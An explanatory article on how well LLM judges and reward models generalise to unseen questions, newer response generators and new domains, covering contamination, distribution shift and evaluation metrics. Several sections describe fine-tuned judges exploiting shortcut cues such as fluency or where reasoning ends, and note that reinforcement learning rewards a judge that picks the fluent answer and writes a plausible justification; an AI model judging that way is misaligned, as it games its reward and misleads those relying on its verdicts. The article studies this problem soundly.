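# How well LLM judges generalise to newly written test sets

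## What does it mean for a test set to be new to an LLM judge?

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, classifies or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use such judges because paying people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes the main uses: ranking models, supplying the reward signal for training new models, and picking the best of several candidate answers. In each case the judge works on text that nobody has checked, so its users depend on an accuracy figure measured earlier on other text. The less the new text resembles the earlier text, the less they can rely on that figure.

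### What a judge does

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two responses and names the better response. If the question asks for the capital of Spain and the responses are "Madrid" and "Barcelona", the judge should choose "Madrid". Tan and colleagues use the same question to show that even a simple comparison requires ranking the criteria. They put following the instruction first, correctness second and style last. The judge should therefore prefer the wrong answer "Barcelona" to the true statement "1+1=2", because "Barcelona" at least attempts to answer the question.

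A judge can also grade one response on a scale, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls pointwise scoring. The judge is often given a correct reference answer to grade against, since its own knowledge may be poor. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to test how recent a model's knowledge is. One of its questions asks on what date the actor Adan Canto died, and the reference answer is 8 January 2024. The judge gives 2 points for a full match, 1 for a partial match and 0 for none, so "January 2024" should earn 1. Grading requires more of a judge than comparing does. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which is about marking students' mathematics, says a grader has to be exact about missing intermediate steps and fine decisions on partial credit.

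A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that gets its instructions for judging in the prompt and has no training for the task. A fine-tuned judge has had further training on example judgements from human raters or from a stronger model such as GPT-4. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common training method. A teacher model writes several verdicts with explanations for each pair of responses, and these are sorted into good and bad by whether they match the known correct verdict. The judge then learns either to imitate the good ones (supervised fine-tuning) or to prefer them to the bad ones (direct preference optimisation).

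A reward model writes no verdict at all. It gives each response a single number, which it has learned from pairs in which people or programs had marked one response as the better. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model. If response A gets the score a and response B gets the score b, the probability that A is the preferred response is

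exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so a reward of 12 has no meaning on its own. Rewards of 2 and 1 give a probability of about 0.73, and so do rewards of 12 and 11.

### How developers test a judge

A judge test set consists of questions, responses and trusted verdicts, which can come from different sources. In *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal work, three legal experts graded each response in a pilot sample, and the developers compared candidate judges with the experts' scores. Tan and colleagues distrust crowdsourced raters on hard material, because people in a hurry favour the longer or more plausible answer. They instead start with questions that have known answers, sample several responses from one model, and pair a correct response with an incorrect one. Other test sets take their verdicts from a language model. *Reference-Free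 Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes the standard pairwise and single-rating sets as based on preferences and ratings from people or GPT-4.

For pairs, the basic measure is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict matches the trusted one. Judges often lean towards whichever response comes first (or second) in the prompt, so careful testers present every pair twice, with the order swapped. Consistent accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge gets right both times. In the notation of Singh and colleagues, slightly simplified, let V(x) be the judge's verdict on a pair x, let T(x) be the trusted verdict, and let x′ be the same pair in the other order. Then

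consistent accuracy = (number of pairs with V(x) = T(x) and V(x′) = T(x′)) / (number of pairs).

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of responses, each in both orders. It gets 60 pairs right in both orders, 25 right in only one and 15 wrong in both. Its ordinary accuracy over the 200 presentations is 72.5%, and its consistent accuracy, which counts only the pairs it gets right in both orders, is 60%. A reward model scores each response separately, so order cannot affect its scores and the two measures are equal.

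The chance level depends on how the test is scored. Random guessing on a single pair gives 50%, and Tan and colleagues compare their scores with that figure even though they show each pair in both orders. A judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders on only 25% of pairs, and a judge that always chose the first response would have a consistent accuracy of zero. A score of 35% can therefore be below one sensible baseline and above another. Tan and colleagues are slightly more lenient than the formula, since they also accept a right verdict in one order with a tie in the other. Malik and colleagues ask the judge to find the one good response among four, which lowers the chance level to 25% and leaves more room between a guesser and a good judge.

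When a judge gives grades, testers usually report the correlation between its scores and the trusted ones. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation compares only their rankings. Neither changes if the judge scores every answer two points too low. When the scale has a few fixed steps, as in *LLMLagBench*, testers can instead use Cohen's kappa, which measures exact agreement and corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

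### Where a judge can have met the material

A test set is fresh for an LLM judge if its items were written after the judge's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Freshness therefore depends on the judge, and a test set loses it as judges with later cutoffs appear. Questions written in March 2026 are fresh for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, whose training data ends in July 2025, but not for Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data runs to June 2026.

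A model can have more than one cutoff date. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1* distinguishes the training data cutoff from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is fullest. The two dates are the same for Fable 5.1, but for Haiku 4.5 Anthropic gives a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025, five months before the training data ends. A question from April 2025 could therefore be in Haiku's training data even though it postdates the model's reliable knowledge. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) reports that the effective cutoff also varies between sources within one training set, so a model may have learned from a recent copy of one website and an old copy of another.

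Models don't reliably report their own training cutoffs. Pęzik and colleagues record that xAI declared a cutoff of November 2024 for Grok-4, while the model's answer was November 2023. OpenAI declared July 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, but the model's answer was September 2021, and its knowledge of news events declined after September 2023. A test set meant to be new should postdate the latest plausible cutoff, because even sparse training data from a period could include it. If a model's weights are public, their release date is a safe upper bound on the cutoff. For a fine-tuned judge, the date on which its developers finished collecting example judgements also matters.

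Test material can reach a judge by several routes. The broadest is pretraining on a huge crawl of the web, which may include a test question, its answer and discussion of both. Judge fine-tuning is narrower but more direct, because the training examples may include the question, the responses and the trusted verdict together. Both can cause contamination, which means that the training data contains test items or close variants of them. Contamination can distort a judge's measured accuracy.

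A test set can also be familiar to a judge when the training data contains no copy of its items. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) considers a judge that is related to the model that produced another model's training data. The two may be the same model, one may descend from the other (by fine-tuning or by training on its outputs), or they may belong to one family, as different versions of GPT do. Suppose GPT-4o writes the training answers for a small model and then judges that model. The small model's responses are new, but they carry GPT-4o's style, wording and format, and GPT-4o may favour them for it. Labels can produce a similar effect. If GPT-4 supplied both the verdicts a judge learned from and the trusted verdicts in the test set, part of the judge's agreement with the test set comes from preferences it learned from GPT-4. Checking dates would not reveal this problem.

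A late date does not guarantee that an item is unseen. If the training data contains an old problem, changing the numbers produces a new item that is almost identical to one in that data. Conversely, old material can be unseen if its owners kept it private. About 70% of *RewardBench 2* consists of previously unreleased queries from real users, and Malik and colleagues checked the prompts for overlap with twenty widely used test sets.

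### Which part of the item is new

Some parts of a test item can be new while others are old. The question may be new, such as one written for a 2025 mathematics competition. Or the question may be old and the responses new. For *JudgeBench*, Tan and colleagues took knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, an existing exam collection, and sampled new responses to them. A judge could have memorised the answer to such a question without having seen the particular mistake in the response it is judging.

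A test set may also be new to a judge because the facts that decide the verdict are new, even where the question and response look ordinary. For example, in February 2024 the European Union set a biological limit of 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of workers' blood. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 whether workers at that level needed intervention, it relied on older, laxer American standards and gave no sign of doubt. A judge with the same gap could mark down a correct response.

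Last, the standard of judgement can change while everything else stays the same. One instruction in *RewardBench 2* is to answer without the letter "u", so a response that would win on general helpfulness loses if it contains a single "u". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts the scoring rule, along with the prompts, as part of a language model's evaluation distribution.

Singh and colleagues give a formal description of the input side. A pairwise judge takes a question and two responses and returns a verdict, with or without an explanation. The question comes from a distribution Q and the responses from a distribution R, so that the judge's inputs come from

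X = Q × R × R.

Q covers the subject and difficulty of the questions. Singh and colleagues count all of GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems, as one question distribution. R covers the characteristics of the response generator, the model that wrote the responses, including its style, its abilities and the quirks of its family. The multiplication signs are shorthand, since each response answers a particular question. Strictly, the formula means drawing a question from Q and then drawing two responses from what the generator writes for that question.

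The questions (Q) and responses (R) can shift separately between training data and test data. If the models that supplied the training responses answer law questions instead of mathematics questions, Q has shifted (and R, in the strict reading, has shifted only as far as the new questions require). If newer models answer the old mathematics questions, only R has shifted. An experimenter can therefore change one while holding the other fixed, as Singh and colleagues do in their experiments on unseen questions and newer models.

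New facts and new standards do not fit into Q or R, because they change the right verdict on an input that may itself be unchanged. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, have terms for the distinction. They write the joint probability of an input x and its correct label y as

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x).

A change in p(x) alone is a covariate shift, and shifts in Q and R are of this type. A change in p(y | x) alone is a label shift, also known as concept shift. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but a compliment to mascara. If a verdict is labelled right in the training data and wrong in the test set, it is hard to say what a judge that generalises well should do. Testers usually deal with this by adding the missing information to the input, such as a rubric or a reference answer in the judge's prompt. The contradiction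 between labels then becomes a new kind of input, and testers can fairly check whether the judge follows the information it was given.

### Unseen and out-of-distribution

An item is unseen if neither it nor a close variant was in the judge's training data. It is out-of-distribution if it differs systematically from that data in topic, style, difficulty, source or format. These terms mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. The table illustrates the difference for an imaginary judge fine-tuned on pairs of answers to mathematics competition problems from 2024 or earlier.

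| | Familiar in kind | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Seen** | A problem from 2023, with the same two answers that the judge met in fine-tuning | An old bar exam question whose official answer was in the pretraining crawl, although the fine-tuning examples contained no law |
| **Unseen** | A problem from the 2025 competition, in the old format and at the usual level, with answers from the same response generators | A contract-drafting task that lawyers wrote in 2026, with a marking scheme of their own |

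For decades the lower left cell was the normal test in machine learning. Hupkes and colleagues recount how researchers split one body of data at random, trained on one part and tested on the other, so that the test items were different but similarly sampled. The upper right cell is possible because a judge is trained in stages. A text can be in its pretraining data even if the model was never trained to judge that sort of text.

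Items much harder than anything in the training data are out-of-distribution by definition, but judges are also less accurate on hard items even when they have trained on plenty of equally hard ones. Any cell of the table can therefore contain easy or hard items, and a comparison between cells that ignores difficulty mixes its effect with that of newness.

The columns are also less certain than the rows. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes how hard it is to define truly out-of-distribution data for a model with massive pretraining. To get a clear case, the researchers trained a small model from scratch on synthetic stories without misspellings and then introduced typing errors. This isn't possible with a commercial prompted judge, because there are no judging examples to compare the test set with and the pretraining data is usually secret. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed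 shift" for cases where researchers assume that training and test data differ without checking, and many claims about prompted judges and unfamiliar material fit this description. *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023) avoids the problem by referring only to seen and unseen tasks.

### Why the difference matters

Suppose a firm chooses a judge because it matched the trusted verdicts on 85% of the pairs in a public test set, but it then matches only 70% on a test set the firm writes itself. If the judge had seen the public pairs, the 85% was inflated and the firm should disregard it. If the firm's pairs are of a different kind, each figure may be accurate for its own kind of pair, and further training on the new kind might close the gap. If the new pairs are simply harder, the judge may be no worse than the firm had thought. More training examples of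 the usual sort would then help little, and the firm would do better to spend the money on a stronger model or on reference answers.

The opposite mistake is to read too much into a good result. A high score on next year's competition problems is decent evidence of how the judge will do on the following year's, if the format stays the same and the same sort of model writes the answers, but it is very weak evidence of how the judge will do on contracts. The second condition is easy to overlook. A firm that buys a judge to compare models not yet released may keep its questions exactly the same, but the judge will be assessing answers from those models, which no existing test set can contain.

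## Why do fine-tuned judges lose accuracy outside their training data?

Fine-tuned judges are easier to study than prompted ones because their developers often publish the training examples, so outsiders can check whether a test set resembles them. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) used this in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, an early systematic comparison of four open judges whose developers had reported accuracy close to that of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They ran each judge on the others' test sets and on several outside ones.

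### Four judges on one another's test sets

The judges were JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, all built on open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. JudgeLM and PandaLM compare two responses, Prometheus grades one at a time, and Auto-J does both. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the trusted ones. For Prometheus, the first three columns come from grading both responses separately and comparing the grades.

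| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | MT-Bench | LLMBar, Manual subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 (own) | 68.2 | 45.3 | 48.7 | 28.3 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 (own) | 40.0 | 55.2 | 26.1 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 (own) | 51.7 | 23.9 |
| Prometheus | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 66.9 | 75.0 |

JudgeLM-7B scored 82.4% on its own test set, close to GPT-4's 84.2%. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, JudgeLM scored 48.7% and GPT-4 scored 66.9%. Because GPT-4's score fell too, some of JudgeLM's 34-point drop probably reflects harder answer pairs or less clear-cut verdicts. The gap between the two judges, which grew from about 2 points to 18, is a better measure of how much accuracy JudgeLM lost outside its training data.

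Fine-tuned judges lost far more performance when the task changed than when only the source of the data changed. On PandaLM's test set, JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM, and Auto-J beat it. All three judges had trained on comparing single-turn answers, so the task was familiar. When Huang and colleagues asked Prometheus to name the better response directly, it scored 24.6% on the JudgeLM test, 30 points less than when it graded the two responses separately. JudgeLM, which had trained on comparisons, also did poorly at grading single responses. Its grades on the Prometheus test had a Pearson correlation of only 0.40 with the trusted grades, against 0.86 for Prometheus and 0.74 for GPT-4.

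The judges had also largely stopped responding to instructions. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their old output format, with no reasoning first, even when told to explain their reasoning before deciding. Auto-J was no better at spotting invented facts with a prompt that described this task (58.3%) than with its usual prompt (59.6%).

### When the worse answer looks better

The lowest scores were on LLMBar, a test set that *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced to separate substance from appearance. Each of its 419 pairs has one response that follows the instruction and one that departs from it. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong response tends to look better, with a more polished tone or tidier format. Some of these pairs combine a weaker model's answer to the instruction with a stronger model's answer to a similar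 but different one. If the instruction asked for a poem about rain, the wrong response might be an elegant poem about snow. The researchers wrote the 46 pairs in the Manual subset themselves. Experts agreed on 94% of a sample of LLMBar, and the researchers cite a figure of 63% for human agreement on MT-Bench.

All four fine-tuned judges scored between 24% and 33% on the Manual subset. Random guessing would score about 50%, so something was steering these judges towards the wrong response. The questions resembled those used in training: Zeng and colleagues drew instructions from Alpaca, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT, and JudgeLM's training questions come partly from ShareGPT and a version of Alpaca. But the relation between how a response looks and whether it is right had changed.

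The comparison with GPT-4 is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the adversarial pairs were selected to be hard, since Zeng and colleagues discarded a candidate pair if most of eight ChatGPT verdicts on it were correct. Second, prompted judges that had not been fine-tuned for judging also did badly, with ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat scoring around or below chance on the adversarial set. A low score on LLMBar therefore shows that a judge relies on appearance, but not that fine-tuning caused it to. (The GPT-4 scores that Huang and colleagues print for LLMBar are identical, on all five subsets, to those Zeng and colleagues had published for an earlier GPT-4 version, so they are probably not a new measurement.) Isolating the effect of fine-tuning requires comparing a judge with the same model before fine-tuning, as some later studies did.

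### The classifier diagnosis

Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning turns a general language model into a task-specific classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a few classes, and that this classifier is overfitted to its training data. To test this, they trained three new models on each judge's training data. The first was Vicuna-7B, a chat model, trained to write its verdict as text. The second was the same model with a simple layer that outputs a class or a grade instead of text. The third was DeBERTa, which is about a twentieth of Vicuna's size and cannot hold a conversation.

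DeBERTa performed about as well as the Vicuna judges on three of the four tests, which suggests that fine-tuned judges make little use of a large language model's general abilities. On the JudgeLM test it scored 81.3%, against 82.4% for the Vicuna that wrote text and 82.2% for the Vicuna that output a class. On the PandaLM test it scored 72.3%, practically the same as the better Vicuna, and on the Prometheus test its grades were about as close to the trusted grades as the Vicunas' were. It fell well behind only on the Auto-J test (31.7% against 47.6%), where Huang and colleagues suspect that many items exceeded DeBERTa's 512-token limit.

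On the Prometheus test, the three models' grades had correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 with each other but only about 0.63 with GPT-4's. Their correlation with the trusted grades was lower than with each other, at 0.81 to 0.85, so the models shared many of their errors. This shows that the training data shaped the verdicts much more than the choice of model did. The agreement is weaker evidence that the models learned something shallow, because three models that had learned a real skill from the same noisy grades would also agree with each other more than with the grades. DeBERTa's success is stronger evidence of shallow learning, and the LLMBar scores are stronger still.

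Huang and colleagues offer a different explanation for part of the LLMBar result. Their DeBERTa classifier, though still poor, beat all four released judges on every adversarial subset. They suggest that a model trained to produce fluent, wordy text also comes to prefer such text when it judges, which would mean some of the bias existed before fine-tuning.

### How a judge comes to rely on a shortcut cue

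To build the training set for *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) collected answers from 11 open models, paired them at random and had GPT-4 score each pair. The models varied in quality, and a better model usually writes more fluent and complete answers and is also more often correct. Fluency therefore predicts GPT-4's verdict on many pairs, including pairs that GPT-4 judged on factual correctness.

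Fine-tuning adjusts the judge's weights to make GPT-4's output more probable. When the more fluent answer in a pair is also the correct one, picking the fluent answer gives the same verdict as checking the facts, so training reinforces both equally. Picking the fluent answer is much easier to learn, because a pretrained model already represents how natural a text is, while checking the facts may require solving the problem. Once the judge gets most verdicts right by fluency, only the remaining minority of pairs can train it to do anything else.

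The developers' own test set usually comes from the same process, so fluency predicts the verdict there too and the judge does well. The trouble appears when someone builds a test set in another way. A simple formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a judge follows the cue on a share c of pairs and checks the content on the rest, with accuracy s when it checks. If the cue points to the right response in a share q of the test pairs, then

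accuracy = c · q + (1 − c) · s.

Suppose a judge follows the cue on 80% of pairs and checks the rest, getting 80% of those right. If the cue is right on 85% of pairs, as it might be in the developers' own test set, the judge scores 84%. It scores 56% if the cue carries no information, and 28% if the cue is right on only 15% of pairs, as on a set like LLMBar. A judge that always checked would score 80% on all three sets. Developers who chose between the two judges using their own test set would therefore pick the cue-follower, even though it does much worse on the other two sets.

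A judge can overfit to the layout of its prompt in the same way. Zhu and colleagues trained a version of JudgeLM on 3,500 examples without reference answers, and it agreed with GPT-4 on 75.9% of test pairs. When they added reference answers at test time, which should have helped, agreement fell to 73.1%, and the share of items on which the judge was biased towards the first response rose from 20% to 29%. Training on a mix of examples with and without references fixed the problem, and agreement reached 76.9% without references and 80.4% with them. A judge can evidently handle variation if its training examples vary in the same way.

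### What happens when the cue moves

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested directly for a shortcut by changing the cue while keeping the correct answer the same. In failure attribution, a judge reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and names the step that caused the failure. They mainly used 311 logs from ALFAgent, an agent that plays text-based games about household tasks. Each run has 30 steps and one deliberate error, which the makers of the test set introduced by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at that step. In one run, the agent is looking for a cellphone and decides to accept a CD instead. Other errors can be spotted only by comparing the step with earlier ones, as when the agent says a book is ready to put away although it has not found one.

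Because of how the errors were introduced, ALFAgent's log includes its reasoning at each step up to and including the error, but not after it. In 310 of the 311 runs, a program can therefore find the error by picking the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content.

Xu and Gao fine-tuned two open models on these logs, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, and trained each twice from different random seeds. They tested the models only on tasks absent from the training data. They then had another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, write a plausible sentence of reasoning for every empty step after the error, so that the reasoning ran to the end of the log while the error stayed at the same step.

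| Judge | Original logs | Reasoning continued to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 100.0%, 99.7% | 2.3%, 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 99.7%, 99.7% | 64.0%, 68.8% |
| Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% |

The fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points, while the prompted judges lost at most 9. The added text may have made the task slightly harder for all the judges, but the prompted judges' small losses suggest that this explains little of the fine-tuned judges' drop. A further control suggests that the fine-tuned judges used the end of the reasoning as a cue. They lost between 1 and 59 points when Xu and Gao added one bland sentence to each step after the error. The two judges tested with the same sentence added to each step before the error lost nothing.

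However, the judges had not learned the simple rule "pick the last step with reasoning". That rule would have moved their answers to step 30, but at most 8.4% moved there. Most of the lost answers moved to steps between the error and the end of the log. A judge can therefore depend on a cue in a more complicated way than its designers would guess, and a test for only the obvious rule would miss that dependence.

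On the altered logs, the 8-billion-parameter judge still beat its untuned version by 17 to 22 points. That may be real skill, but the wording of the faulty steps is a second cue. A simple word-counting classifier that looks at one step at a time found the error in all 311 original runs and in 91% of the altered ones. The experiment also covers only one agent and one way of introducing errors. Even so, it shows a weakness in the usual practice of testing on held-out examples. The test runs came from the same process as the training runs and carried the same cue, so a score near 100% did not show whether the judge would stay accurate without it.

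### Charts, molecules and medical translation

*Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025) changed the subject matter and compared a fine-tuned judge with its untuned base model, Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that reads both images and text. The judge, ChartJudge-2B, was fine-tuned on 9,725 judgements by Gemini 1.5 Pro about descriptions of charts. It was better than the base model at comparing pairs on three chart tests. On one of these, a set of questions about charts, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 61.7%. Part of the improvement came from following the requested format, since the share of outputs in that format rose from 79% to 96%.

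The researchers then gave both models 3,000 pairs of captions for images of molecules. The untuned model agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts on 80.3% of pairs, while ChartJudge agreed on 49.5%. Unlike in the comparison with GPT-4, model size cannot explain this gap. Fine-tuning had made the model worse at a task it could already do. However, only two models wrote all the captions, so a judge could have scored well by favouring the style of the one GPT-4o preferred. ChartJudge had also become more biased on charts, where a combined measure of its sensitivity to response length and order rose from 63.5% to 79.5%.

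Laskar and colleagues mention catastrophic forgetting as a possible cause, meaning that new training overwrites an older ability. In shortcut learning, by contrast, the judge never acquires the right ability. Training more lightly or mixing in old tasks can reduce forgetting, but it does little to stop the judge from using a cue in the new examples as a shortcut.

In machine translation, forgetting does not seem to be the cause. Researchers in that field use metrics, models that score a translation much as a reward model scores a response. Some, such as COMET, learn from human ratings collected at WMT, a yearly competition whose texts often come from the same fields, such as news. For *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) collected about 25,000 new expert ratings of biomedical translations in 11 language directions. To allow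 for differences in difficulty between the biomedical and WMT texts, they measured each metric's advantage over old methods that only count matching words or characters and have no training data to overfit.

Fine-tuned metrics had a clear advantage on WMT texts and a much smaller one on biomedical texts, where it sometimes vanished or turned negative. Metrics that use a pretrained model without training on human ratings showed no such gap. Zouhar and colleagues then retrained COMET and tracked its biomedical scores during training. If COMET had been forgetting what it learned in pretraining, those scores would have started high and dropped sharply as it saw more WMT ratings. They didn't drop sharply, and COMET was weak on biomedical text at every stage. The method could handle medical text once it had relevant examples. Adding 1,000 biomedical ratings to the training data raised COMET's Kendall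 correlation with the experts (a measure of how well two rankings agree) from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328.

COMET was still the most accurate metric on the biomedical texts, so its fine-tuning had transferred, though less well than WMT results suggested. On molecules, ChartJudge fell below the model it was fine-tuned from. For someone choosing a judge, how it compares with the alternatives matters more than how much accuracy it lost. A fine-tuned judge that has lost 15 points may still be the best one available, and the only way to find out is to run the alternatives on the same new material.

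Reward models are also sensitive to unfamiliar text. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, describes an experiment in which replacing some words of the responses with random ones cut a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. But random words can make a good answer worse, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop.

### Judges that do transfer

Zhu and colleagues reported much better results for JudgeLM than Huang and colleagues did, partly because they also trained a version with 33 billion parameters. That version agreed with people on 75.2% of items in PandaLM's test set, which JudgeLM had not trained on. By Zhu and colleagues' category labels, 49% of the PandaLM items were kinds of task missing from their own test set, which has the same categories as the training data.

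They also tried ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to chatbots that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. JudgeLM-33B labelled 89.7% of messages correctly, GPT-4 88.1%, and OpenAI's specialised moderation tool 89.7%. But the precision and recall that Zhu and colleagues report for JudgeLM and GPT-4 imply that only about 13% of the messages were toxic, so a judge that called everything harmless would be about 87% accurate. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on the toxic messages, is more informative. It was 60.3 for JudgeLM, 60.9 for GPT-4 and 61.4 for the moderation tool.

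JudgeLM therefore transferred to a new task about as well as its teacher. This is evidence that fine-tuned judges can be useful outside their training data. JudgeLM may still have learned shortcuts, though, because an average score on ToxicChat cannot show whether its usual cues happened to work there. Huang and colleagues also tested two smaller judges on ToxicChat, with a different set-up. Auto-J scored 87.4% and Prometheus 77.1%, both clearly below GPT-4's 94.5%.

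### Does learning to reason first solve the problem?

Since 2025, developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning to train judges to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The model produces several attempts, and training makes those that earn a higher reward more likely. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) motivated this approach by analysing ordinary fine-tuning. They sorted PandaLM's test items into five groups by type of application and estimated how many items in each needed reasoning to judge. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the F1 score by 15 points in the group where 7% of items needed reasoning, but by under 6 points in the group where 29% did. Five groups are weak evidence of a trend, but we would expect this pattern if fine-tuning mostly taught judges to recognise easy cases.

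They then trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge by reinforcement learning on JudgeLM's data and compared it with the same base model after ordinary fine-tuning on that data. On JudgeLM's own test set, the reasoning judge scored slightly higher, 83.7% against 82.0%. On PandaLM's test set, which neither model had trained on, its lead was larger, 78.3% against 73.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning also helped there, since the untuned model scored 64.0%.

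But that is a modest change of material, and JudgeLRM did poorly when others tested it more widely. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, ran it on three public test sets for reward models, where it averaged 64.3%, the lowest in their comparison, while GPT-4o averaged 77.7%. Learning to reason on one narrow dataset was evidently not enough to make it accurate on a wider range of material.

Their own judge, RM-R1, had broader training. It first learned to imitate reasoning written by stronger models, then was trained by reinforcement learning on preferences about chat, code and mathematics. It is prompted to classify each question as reasoning or chat. It solves reasoning questions itself before looking at the responses, and writes its own marking criteria for chat questions. The best 32-billion-parameter version averaged 81.5% on the three test sets. It scored 91.8% on the mathematics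 part of one of them, compared with 73% for the best earlier model.

RM-R1, a fine-tuned judge, beat GPT-4o on average across several outside test sets, so Huang and colleagues' 2024 conclusion that fine-tuned judges are no general substitute for GPT-4 does not hold for every such judge. RM-R1 also solves the problem before judging the answers, which gives it something besides style to judge them by. But its training included mathematics and code, so its gains in those subjects are partly gains on the kind of material it was trained on.

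Reinforcement learning does not remove the incentive to use a shortcut either. RM-R1 receives a reward of +1 if its final verdict is right and −1 if it is wrong, regardless of its reasoning. JudgeLRM's reward also depends on its scores and output format, but not on whether its argument is sound. A judge that picks the more fluent answer and then writes a plausible justification would get the same reward as one that checks the answers, as long as the more fluent answer is the correct one in training. Giving the judge tools can make checking easier. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a judge that learns to write and run code while it deliberates, with gains of up to 7.7% over other reasoning judges in pairwise comparison. Running code can show that a well-written answer is wrong, but only for questions that code can settle.

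The ALFAgent experiment does not settle this question, because Xu and Gao trained their judges to output only the number of the faulty step. A more direct test would be to train a reasoning judge on the same logs, fill in the missing reasoning after the error, and check whether the judge still finds the right step.

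## Do judges cope with unseen questions and with answers from newer models?

The questions and models a judge assesses will change even if its subject, task and output format stay the same. Singh and colleagues (ICLR 2026) measured these two changes separately. They first varied the distribution of responses while keeping the distribution of questions fixed, then compared judges on questions from the training data and on other questions from the same collection.

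### The experiment

The questions came from MMLU-Pro and from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 Olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. Each response generator attempted each question 20 times, and its strength was measured by its pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct. The weak generators had pass rates of 17% to 26% on DeepScaleR and 34% to 43% on MMLU-Pro. The strong ones had pass rates of 42% to 50% on DeepScaleR and 56% to 69% on MMLU-Pro. The weak group, which includes Gemma 2 and Qwen2 models, represents the models that exist when a judge is trained, and the strong group, which includes Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models, represents those that come later.

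Each pair contains a correct and an incorrect response from the same generator, so judges could not use differences in style between models to pick the correct one. Singh and colleagues also excluded each judge's own base model from the generators, because models tend to favour their own answers.

They fine-tuned three base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. Each judge trained on about 70,000 examples built from either weak or strong responses, with GPT-4o as the teacher model. They used three training recipes: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO), and both at once with equal weight. That gives 18 judges for DeepScaleR and 12 for MMLU-Pro, where the study has no Llama scores. Each test split had about 2,500 pairs, and they measured consistent accuracy.

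### Five differences between accuracies

Let A(t, e) be the consistent accuracy of a judge trained on responses from group t and tested on responses from group e. Mistral-24B trained with DPO scored as follows on DeepScaleR questions that were not in its training data.

| | Tested on weak responses | Tested on strong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on weak responses | 68.56 | 65.36 |
| Trained on strong responses | 66.30 | 69.73 |
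| Before any training | 40.75 | 38.03 |

Four of the five metrics are differences between cells in the first two rows. The first is the change in accuracy when an existing judge moves from the models it trained on to stronger ones:

FutureProof = A(weak, strong) − A(weak, weak) = 65.36 − 68.56 = −3.20.

The second is the gain on strong responses from training a new judge on strong responses:

RefreshAdvantage = A(strong, strong) − A(weak, strong) = 69.73 − 65.36 = +4.37.

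The third compares the new judge with the old one on the old models' responses, which matters to anyone who replaces a judge in an established test:

BackCompatibility = A(strong, weak) − A(weak, weak) = 66.30 − 68.56 = −2.26.

The fourth is the new judge's accuracy on old responses relative to its accuracy on the kind it trained on:

CompatibilityShift = A(strong, weak) − A(strong, strong) = 66.30 − 69.73 = −3.43.

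The fifth metric, QuestionGen, keeps the group of generators fixed and changes the questions. It is the judge's accuracy on unseen questions minus its accuracy on new responses to questions from the training data. The weak-trained Mistral judge scored 76.57% on seen questions and 68.56% on unseen ones, so its QuestionGen was −8.01. The strong-trained judge scored 79.12% on seen questions and 69.73% on unseen ones, so its QuestionGen was −9.39.

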